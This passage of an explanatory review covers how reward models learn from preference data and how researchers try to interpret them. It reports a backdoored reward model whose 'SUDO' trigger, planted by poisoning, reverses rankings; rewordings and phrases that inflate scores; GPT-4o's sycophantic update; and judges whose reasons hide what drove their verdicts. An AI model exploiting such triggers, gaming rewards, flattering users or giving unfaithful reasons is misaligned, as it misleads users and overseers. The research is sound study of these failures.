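They also looked for length bias in the original HH-RLHF data, where nobody had added any. Survey respondents judged that the annotator had made the wrong choice in 47 of the 100 comparisons that the method ranked as most harmful, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random. So the method is useful for finding suspicious choices, although respondents judged 38 of the 100 it flagged to be correct and the rest to be ties.

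As few as 50 test comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. The score for detecting length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.620 when the test comparisons came from a different dataset. The researchers also had to know which bias they were looking for to build the test set, whereas Movva and colleagues' method can find preferences that nobody has suggested.

The estimates for a large reward model can't feasibly be checked against an exact calculation, so it is hard to know how accurate they are. The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The matrix H is far too large to invert, so the researchers used an approximation whose worst-case error grows with the square of the size of each layer. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

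They retrained reward models after reversing the choices that the estimates had marked as harmful, and test accuracy improved. This result supports the estimates for groups of comparisons, but the estimate for any single comparison could still be badly wrong. Each estimate also applies to only one trained network. Reward models from different training runs can disagree considerably, so a comparison that matters a great deal in one run may matter less in another.

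### Why a predictive feature may not be the reason

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability do much worse than others of the same length. The annotators were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices might still learn to score sustainability low, even when a user asks about it.

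Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to explain when this kind of mistake can happen. They suppose that each person would make some choice for every possible pair of responses, but we observe only their choices for the pairs they saw. To predict the others, we need to know how changing a response in a particular way, such as by adding jargon, would affect the choice.

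One obstacle is confounding, which occurs when something affects both which comparisons people see and how they choose. Suppose some users are doctors. They ask more specialised questions, so they see more answers full of medical terms, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Jargon will therefore tend to win in the data. A reward model without information about who is asking may then favour jargon for patients too, although no patient preferred it. The user's profession is hidden context, and it distorts the model more here because it affects the prompts as well as the choices.

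Prediction can also be hard when features rarely occur separately. Complete answers are usually long, for example, so the data contain few answers that are both complete and short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how such correlations affect reward models, using responses from UltraFeedback, which have separate ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices between responses using a rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions a weight of three quarters. They then trained reward models on datasets that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated, and tested each model on similar data and on data in which the correlation was negative.

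| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test on such data would hardly reveal the problem. The correlation between the two features is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so a real reward model could easily be affected. With unlimited data, the reward model could in principle separate the features unless they were perfectly correlated. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, however, finds that in a simplified class of policies, standard training leads to some reliance on irrelevant features even with unlimited data, partly because they correlate with relevant ones. The paper proposes training on ties as a remedy.

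Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also studied confounding in HH-RLHF, where annotators who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests and annotators who judged harmlessness mostly saw attempts to provoke harmful answers. They used a version of the dataset with artificial labels added, so that every comparison had a preferred response for each criterion, and their reward models took the criterion as an input. When the training data paired each criterion only with its usual type of prompt, all the models scored below 55% accuracy on the opposite combination, such as judging the helpfulness of responses to a harmful request.

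Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the unusual combinations. Separate output layers for the two criteria also helped, as did training the network to ignore signs of which criterion was in use. These techniques require developers to know each annotator's aim, which they usually don't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend changing how developers collect data, for instance by assigning prompts to annotators at random or deliberately varying one feature of a response.

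A developer can predict what a reward model will learn even when the data is confounded. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause annotators' choices. If jargon predicts those choices, the reward model may well score responses with jargon higher, even if annotators chose them for other reasons. But the developer can't infer from this that annotators valued jargon, and might mispredict the scores of responses that contain jargon without the qualities that usually accompany it.

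### Forecasting what a policy will learn

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on policies they trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each policy was in effect an implicit reward model, but the researchers measured its responses.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to imitate example answers. They then measured which groups of features were more active in the chosen responses of Dolci, a public preference dataset, than in the rejected ones. They predicted that training would make these groups more common in the policy's responses. This prediction accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the frequency of different groups changed.

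Forecasts about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58% of the variation. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have had little effect. Both sets of forecasts relied on the starting model's internal features, so they are not predictions from the data alone. They also don't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar prompts, because they were tested on prompts from Dolci itself.

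Some of the forecasts concerned behaviour that developers would want to know about in advance. The researchers found that many of Dolci's chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and, as they predicted, the trained policy refused fewer harmful requests than the starting model. They also correctly predicted more flattery in answers about physics and more links in answers on sensitive topics. Almost all of those links turned out to be made up.

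Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop policies from learning unwanted behaviour. They could remove the training text that showed it, or add a prompt during training that asked for it, so that the policy had less reason to produce it unprompted. They could also alter the model's internal state during training, or subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

where s measures how strongly a response shows the behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty.

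The penalty method worked best for safety. Reversing its sign to reward refusals of harmful requests made policies refuse more of these requests, generally without refusing more harmless ones. This held across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But when targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold type, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emojis.

The researchers had less success with behaviour limited to particular prompts. They targeted flattery about physics, fan fiction on questionable themes, recognition of benchmark questions, and made-up links. All four decreased on average, but only the fall in made-up links was statistically significant. Removing the relevant fan fiction from the preference data didn't stop the policy from writing it. The researchers found many more such examples in the data from the earlier stage of training, when the model learned to imitate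 answers. The starting model was also already sycophantic in general, and even a large penalty during preference training barely changed this. Studying only the preference data would therefore have missed the main source of both tendencies.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in May.

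According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In its early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen even if each signal's scores stayed the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the signal from users' ratings scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the ratings count for half as much as the main signal, the candid reply scores 0.25 points higher overall. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores 0.5 points higher.

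OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to detecting a bias in that feedback.

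OpenAI could probably have predicted from the data that the update would make the model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that annotators tend to favour responses that match a user's beliefs, and a study of the thumbs-up ratings might have found the same. The size of the increase was harder to predict, because it also depended on how strongly the other reward signals counteracted users' ratings.

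## Whether a reward model can be understood by inspecting it alone

OpenAI could study the ratings behind its own reward signals. Outsiders who download a public reward model usually have only its weights, often with little documentation of the comparisons used to train it. They can still give the network any input, read its internal activity, and change that activity while it runs. If these methods were enough to show what a reward model represents, its training history would matter only for explaining how it came to represent those things.

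### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave a reward model the "greatest thing ever" question and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 models about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. This ranks every possible one-token answer, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what the model might favour.

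Christian and colleagues scored individual tokens with ten public reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark. In all ten, most tokens got low scores and a few scored far above the rest. The lowest-scoring tokens in one Gemma-based model were mostly slurs and words for violence, while in a Llama-based model from the same developer they were mostly broken pieces of code. Both models also put some words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appeared mainly in responses that annotators rejected. The ranking can't confirm this, but counting how often the words appear in the preferred and rejected training responses could.

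When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, negative words scored higher than positive ones. But the "worst" ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the "best" ranking, because many tokens scored low on both questions and a few evasive answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both.

The framing also affected how sharply the models distinguished between words. When the question was about the best thing, nine of the ten models separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more than they separated mildly negative words from very negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five models showed the reversal. Developers normally ask annotators which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses.

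Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, this held in eight models for the worst thing but in only two for the best thing. They suggest that the base model's knowledge of which words are common may have influenced the scores.

An exhaustive search quickly becomes impossible for longer answers, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. The researchers instead started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. In the smallest Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.562 as a single token, while "LIFE" between two asterisks and a full stop scored 9.445. The complete one-token ranking therefore revealed little about how high a slightly longer answer could score. Many of the strings this search found were ungrammatical, and a policy would be unlikely to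 produce them.

### How the rankings compare with people's

Christian and colleagues also compared the ten models with users of EloEverything, a website that shows two items, which can be things, people or concepts, and asks which ranks higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items from 12,515 users. Each reward model scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

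Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a model and the website's users was 0.29, or agreement on about 64% of pairs if we ignore ties. The average between two models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

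Some of the differences were very large. The website's users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among users and 5,913th among the models, and "Black people" ranked about 200th among users and 6,591st among the models.

These figures aren't evidence that the models misrepresent their annotators' preferences. The website's users are volunteers who see pictures, may not represent the wider population, and may take "rank higher" to mean "more important". Buyl and colleagues compared reward models with the annotators who supplied their training data and found much closer agreement. The ambiguity of "rank higher" might explain a fall of a few hundred places for "Universe", but it can hardly explain one of more than 6,000. Christian and colleagues suggest that a reward model given no context may score some terms low because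 they are offensive in some contexts, though appropriate in others.

### Deleting the question

Another way to test a reward model's behaviour is to remove part of its input. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with reward models for mathematics. These learned from labels marking solutions or steps as correct or incorrect, not from comparisons, so their scores are meant to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

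In one test, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows the average percentage of correct picks across four sets of problems. The outcome model learned from labels for whole solutions, and the process model from labels for individual steps.

| What the reward model saw | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
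| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| The question and the whole solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| The solution without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| The solution with a different question | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| The question and the second half of the solution | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| The question and the first half of the solution | 32.6 | 29.7 |

The reward model still provided about three-quarters of its benefit when the question was deleted. When a different reward model chose from 16 solutions by a larger language model, deleting the question lowered accuracy only from 67.4% to 67.2%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and don't check whether it follows from the question.

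However, the models do use the question when they have one, because replacing it with a different question removed the whole benefit (fourth row). A perfect grader would behave the same way. Nearly all of the eight solutions would be wrong answers to the different question, so they should all get low scores, and picking the highest would be no better than picking at random. When there is no question, a grader can often infer it from the solutions, which tend to repeat its numbers and goal.

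Xu and colleagues also changed the numbers in the questions. This altered the scores more than deleting the question did, especially for school arithmetic. Again, a good grader's scores should change in this way. A better test of their conclusion would use coherent solutions to slightly misread questions. High scores for those would show that the model rewards consistency over correctness.

### Splitting a score into contributions

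To find out why a response got its score, researchers can look inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has two components. The attention component moves information between tokens, and the other, called an MLP, processes each token separately. Each component adds a list of numbers to a running total, which starts with an embedding of the token. In a network with 32 layers, the final hidden state is therefore

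h = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆₄

where e is the embedding and each c is what one component added. Because the scalar head takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with fixed weights w, the score splits in the same way:

r = w · e + w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · c₆₄ + b

where b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the head's weights are 2 and −1, and two components add (1, 0) and (1, 3). The first contributes 2 points and the second contributes 2 − 3 = −1, for a total score of 1.

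The network rescales the running total just before the head, which complicates the split. The split is still exact if we rescale every contribution by the same amount, but that amount depends on all the components together. The software library in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) leaves out this rescaling when it analyses intermediate layers, which Nadaf describes as a small inconsistency.

Nadaf applied the library to two public reward models, ArmoRM and a Llama-based model from Skywork, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. ArmoRM combines 19 labelled scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 sets of head weights, and the split is only approximate. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

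We can also apply the head's weights to the running total after each layer, to see when a preference appears. In the Skywork model, the gap between two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point on average between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the type of pair. Earlier layers may already contain the relevant information in a form that the head's weights don't pick up, so the Skywork result doesn't establish that the model computes its preference late.

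### When contribution and effect differ

Nadaf used activation patching to test whether components with large contributions are important. This method runs the network on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output from a run on the rejected response, and measures how much the score changes.

Nadaf did this for all 64 components and compared their ranking by effect with their ranking by contribution. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings match, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

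| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A component's contribution did not predict how much changing it affected the score. In the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but replacing their outputs had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

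A component's contribution can differ from the effect of changing it because the contribution includes only what the component adds directly to the score, while the effect also includes any resulting changes in what later components do. Suppose component A detects that an answer is on topic and passes on this signal without adding to the score itself. Component B turns the signal into 2 points. A later component, C, normally adds nothing, but it makes up any part of those 2 points that B fails to provide.

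| Component | Contribution to the score | Fall in the score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Without A, neither B nor C receives the signal, so the score falls by 2. Without B, C provides the 2 points and the score stays the same. C looks irrelevant on both measures, yet it is why removing B has no effect on the score. We would have to remove B and C together to discover that the score depends on them.

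Nadaf attributes the negative correlations to this kind of redundancy, but that can't be the whole explanation. No component comes after the last MLP to compensate for a change in it, so replacing its output at the last token, where the head reads the score, should change the score by roughly the difference between the contributions of the original and replacement outputs. The library copies activity position by position until the shorter response ends, so if the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activity. This may be why the replacement had no effect.

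The large effects in early layers are also hard to interpret. The two responses in the Skywork model's helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 points on average, so a 30-point change suggests that patching created an internal state unlike any that ordinary text produces. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can do this and that the test used only one pair of each type. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how reward models are organised, although the example shows why contributions and effects can differ.

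### What classifiers can read from the hidden state

Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of a response from a network's hidden state, while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks. The probes predict whether a response is harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose, using about 10,000 to 15,000 rated responses for training and about 1,000 for testing.

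On the version of the benchmark with two labels per task, probes of a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for a baseline listed as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself. Preference training seems to have helped most with harmlessness, where accuracy was 90.9% for the reward model and 80.4% for the baseline. The difference was smaller for complexity, where accuracy was 91.1% for the reward model and 89.1% for the baseline.

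Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states. But if the baseline is the ordinary language model, most of what the probes found was there before preference training. The paper also describes its baselines as models trained on preference data, so the comparison isn't entirely clear. High accuracy can also be misleading. Probes on five different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which may only mean that they gave every response the more common label.

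Even if a probe accurately predicts a property, the score may not depend on that property. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first tracks accuracy and the second tracks verbosity. If the head's weights are 1 and 0, a probe can read verbosity perfectly even though verbosity has no effect on the score.

Huo and colleagues found that reward models with better probe results also trained better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for each property probed. They trained ten reward models from two base models, using 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons for each. Larger datasets may have improved both the probe results and the policies, so the correlations don't show that the policies improved because these properties were easier to read from the reward models.

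Huo and colleagues also grouped the hidden states of rated responses and measured how far each new response was from the nearest group. During policy training, they ignored the scores of responses that were far from every group. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, versus 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they ignored the scores of the same number of responses chosen at random. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the score relies on the property in question, but distance only measures similarity. The experiment supports the more modest claim that scores are less trustworthy for responses unlike the rated ones.

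### Looking for the features behind a score

A probe can only find properties that researchers have already labelled. Riggs (2024), in the forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features without choosing them in advance. The reward model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Riggs used a separate autoencoder, with about 32,000 features, for each of six layers. Riggs then took the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gaps in score, used a quick approximation to find the 300 features that seemed to affect the scores most, and removed these features one at a time to measure their actual effects.

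One feature was active when a response said "I don't know". Removing the feature raised the score of one such response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features were active on repeated text, web addresses, and the phrase "No problem!" after a thank-you.

These features suggested ways to manipulate the score. Riggs found that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and that admitting a mistake and telling the user they were right raised scores more. The model scored made-up web addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

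The features explained only part of these differences. Riggs removed the five most important web-address features, but this didn't close the gap between responses with addresses and responses without them. Some features seemed to respond to films and famous people, but Riggs couldn't use them to change scores in the expected way. Autoencoders for later layers also worked poorly, although the head's input takes its final form there.

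One reader asked whether the autoencoders were necessary, since people can read high-scoring responses, form a hypothesis and test it by editing the text. Riggs replied that an edit often changes several things at once. For example, shortening a response may also remove its final punctuation, and the features can reveal this.

Another reader checked the training data. In comparisons where only one response contained "https://", annotators chose that response 199 times and rejected it 940 times. For "I don't know", the figures were 165 and 230. The web address counts probably explain the penalty that Riggs had found by inspecting the network. The penalty is a poor guide to the 199 comparisons where annotators chose the response with the address. The reader pointed out that we don't know how the model handles those cases, because it might score them correctly using other features.

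### Three findings about a feature

Researchers might say that a reward model "represents" length when a probe can predict length from the hidden state, when the part of the hidden state that varies with length contributes to the score, or when changing that part changes the score. In the first case length is decodable, and in the third the network uses that part of the hidden state.

Length could be decodable without contributing to the score, like verbosity in the two-number example. A component that carries length information could contribute to the score without being needed, like component B, or be needed without contributing directly, like component A. Holding Shinoda and colleagues' length neurons constant barely improved accuracy, which illustrates the risk of confusing these findings.

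*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), uses a language model's refusals to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activity, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't establish that the layer produces or represents refusals. If changing the layer's activity changes how often the model refuses, this establishes the effect for the prompts the researchers tested. The model might still have other ways of refusing, and the result might not hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

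Joshi and colleagues also question the labels people give to features. A label such as "web addresses" may predict when a feature is active on new text, but several other labels might predict this equally well. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, since the two look and weigh the same and we can't tell them apart until we bring a magnet near them. Similarly, if length and thoroughness always go together in the test examples, we can't tell which of them a feature represents.

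Nadaf calculated a direction for "agreement" in the Skywork model's hidden states by contrasting pairs of responses, and found that adding one unit of it raised the score by about 1 point. Nadaf did the same for five other concepts, including verbosity and hedging. For all six, the effect on the score was between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the head's weights, a measure of how closely they point the same way. We therefore learned little from the interventions that we couldn't have worked out from the head's weights. Adding the "agreement" direction raised the score, but the model scored the sycophantic response lower in both pairs that Nadaf used to test for sycophancy.

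A feature that passes all three tests might still have no content that can be right or wrong, because in the theories of Shea and Williams, the model's history determines what counts as correct.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

The results of inspection also depend on which inputs researchers choose. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows how easily a preference can change when the wording does. The researchers took pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked correctly and found the five tokens in each response that affected the scores most. They had GPT-4o reword the text at those points without changing its meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking reversed.

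Researchers searched for rewordings that would reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses, and found them for 28–64% of the correctly ranked pairs, depending on the reward model and the dataset. For two recent Skywork models, the rankings reversed for about 40% of pairs about harmful requests and over 60% of pairs about factual questions. Because the researchers were looking for reversals, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would cause one. The rewording may also change more than the researchers intended. In one example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a person might also like less.

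The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the reworded pairs from the originals, using activity from a middle layer. For the pairs about harmful requests, classifiers that used the average hidden state were only 51–56% accurate, close to guessing, while those that used features from a sparse autoencoder were 92–95% accurate. The autoencoder computes its features from the same layer's hidden states, so the information was there, but the first classifiers missed it. A probe may therefore fail to find a property only because it is the wrong kind of probe.

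Other researchers had planted a hidden flaw in one of the reward models by corrupting 10% of its training examples. The model correctly ranked 73.9% of ordinary pairs about harmful requests, compared with between 53.0% and 63.8% for the three other models tested. But when the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt just before the response, it reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

This model would have looked like the best of the four on an ordinary accuracy test. Exhaustive token search would probably have missed the flaw, because it varies the answer while keeping the prompt fixed. A classifier using the autoencoder's features recognised pairs containing the trigger with 92.7% accuracy, but the researchers had trained it on examples containing "SUDO", so they already knew what to look for. Someone with access to the training data could have found the trigger more directly, by noticing that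 the same odd word kept appearing in comparisons where the worse response was labelled as better.

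## Reward models built to state their own criteria

Researchers who inspect a finished reward model often have to know what to look for, as with the "SUDO" trigger. Some developers try to avoid this problem by designing reward models that make their criteria explicit. Such a model might compute its score from labelled parts, or write out reasons before choosing a response. How much we can learn from these labels and reasons depends on where they come from.

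### ArmoRM's labelled components

ArmoRM, the public reward model that Razin and colleagues used as a stand-in for human preferences, combines 19 scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024) built it from FsfairX, the model that scored the autumn-leaf answers. They froze the network and added 19 heads, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state.

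Each head learned to predict a particular set of ratings. The "helpsteer-helpfulness" head predicts the helpfulness rating a group of 200 annotators in the US would give a response, while "ultrafeedback-helpfulness" predicts GPT-4's rating under different instructions. Wang and colleagues kept the two heads separate for this reason.

Most of the components rose with verbosity, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity component from each:

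r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted component had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset, though it might still have one on other data. A small network called a gate then reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and gives each component a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The final score is

R = g₁(x) r′₁ + g₂(x) r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉

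where gᵢ(x) is the weight of component i for prompt x. The gate learned from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

ArmoRM's labels describe its training, because each one identifies the ratings that a component learned to predict, but they are a less reliable guide to what the model does with a new prompt. In an example from Wang and colleagues' documentation for the model, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the response lists some. The component with the largest weight is "code-complexity", at 0.199, although neither text contains any code. The gate learned whatever weights helped to predict annotators' choices, and its training didn't require those weights to make sense given the labels. The five components that predict HelpSteer ratings were still fairly accurate in this example, all within about 0.7 points of the actual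 ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

The breakdown into components also isn't unique. For any one prompt, the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so an ordinary scalar head could compute it. Suppose a score is half helpfulness plus half honesty. If we replaced these components with their sum and their difference, half the sum plus none of the difference would give every response the same score as before. The first breakdown is preferable because the model was trained on a set of ratings for helpfulness and another for honesty.

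Researchers might check whether a component tracks its label by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response annotators preferred, but the result depends heavily on which comparisons they use. Suppose a component measures verbosity perfectly, and annotators chose the more concise answer 60% of the time. The component would agree with them on 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. On pairs where people had judged which answer was more verbose, it would be right every time. A component can also do well on a test of a quality it doesn't measure. If helpful answers are usually honest too, an honesty component will do well at predicting which answer is more helpful. For a better test, researchers can use datasets that rate each quality separately and select pairs that differ in one quality but are alike in the others.

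### Concept bottlenecks

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, object that ArmoRM's labels overlap, that its datasets each cover only some of the labels, and that nobody evaluated the components separately. They propose a concept-bottleneck reward model, in which everything that affects the score has to pass through a short list of concepts. A small network takes an embedding of the prompt and response and estimates ten concepts, such as correctness and safety, along with its uncertainty about each. A second network uses the prompt to set a weight for each concept, and the score is the weighted sum of the concept estimates.

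The names again come from training labels. For each concept, a judge based on GPT-4o decided which of two responses was better. Because these labels are expensive, Laguna and colleagues compared ways of choosing which ones to collect. When they chose the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty, its accuracy on the concepts improved faster than when they chose at random, and its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

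These results measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so they don't show whether the "honesty" value depends on honesty or on something that tends to accompany it. Training may mix other qualities into the concept values, because they are trained to predict overall preferences as well as the concept labels. If length helps to predict which response wins, the "honesty" value can reduce the loss by rising slightly with length. ArmoRM's heads were trained only on ratings, so predicting preferences could not affect them in this way.

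### Naming features after training

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid choosing concepts in advance. To build their model, SARM, they first train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a language model reading general text. They then discard the later layers, freeze the part of the autoencoder that computes features, and train the earlier layers and a new head on comparisons. The score is

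r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any response. The features Riggs found in an existing reward model explained only part of the differences in score, but SARM's features account for the whole score by design.

After training, GPT-4o names the features by reading passages that activate each one and describing what they have in common. Each name is therefore a hypothesis about when the trained network activates that feature, and some look doubtful. One feature that raises the score is called "Ethical considerations", but one of its listed examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may respond partly to polite endings. Other features have no name because they are rarely active.

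Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could adjust SARM's preferences by changing a weight. They picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the correct responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for the others. They report this for only one feature, and only in charts.

Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. Doubling wᵢ adds zᵢwᵢ to a response's score, and this term is zero when the feature is inactive. So the experiment mainly shows which responses activate the feature. A feature that detected polite refusals might give a similar result to one that detected safety.

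SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the autoencoder's trained features. This is good evidence that the features help predict preferences, but it doesn't test whether the names GPT-4o gave them are accurate.

### Verdicts with written reasons

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique, and then gives a verdict. The critique can influence the verdict because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones. But those earlier tokens also include the responses, so the verdict can depend on something in the responses that the critique leaves out.

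Developers often train these models by rewarding every verdict that matches the annotator's. With only two possible verdicts, a guess earns the reward half the time, whatever the critique contains. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human-written ones and found that the critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model's.

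In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The reward model correctly prefers the first answer, but its critique calls both answers factually correct and praises the first one's structure. The human critique says the second answer contains historical errors.

To get these percentages, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the models' critiques, including its own, with the human ones. They checked this method on only 49 examples, where it was right 80–94% of the time, depending on how they measured similarity. The method also counts a critique as flawed if it misses the human critique's main points, even if it gives a different, valid reason.

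The researchers then trained a reward model with a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques resembled human ones. A policy trained with this reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39% against a policy whose reward model had learned from verdicts alone. Better critiques may therefore make a reward model more useful.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between verdicts and reasons. The best of the 19 language models they tested gave only about 40% of the reasons that people gave. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response about as often as the larger o3 but gave roughly half as many of the human reasons. When a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, o3-mini listed the heading "Under 100 Characters" as a strength of one response, while o3 pointed out that the other response exceeded the limit.

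Both studies test whether a model's stated reasons are good, not whether they are the model's actual reasons. The reward model in the French Revolution example may have preferred the first answer for its structure, in which case its critique accurately described a poor reason. A model trained on human critiques could also learn to write the reasons people give while something else determines its verdicts.

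Researchers can test a model's written reasons by changing something that shouldn't affect its choice and checking whether the reasons mention it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labelled one response in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first response by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. On 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o's rate changed by 30 points, also without any mention of the dates. Two other models mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on the factual pairs, and their rates still changed by more than 30 points.

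The six models tested are fairly old, so newer ones may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a written reason can leave out something that changes the verdict.

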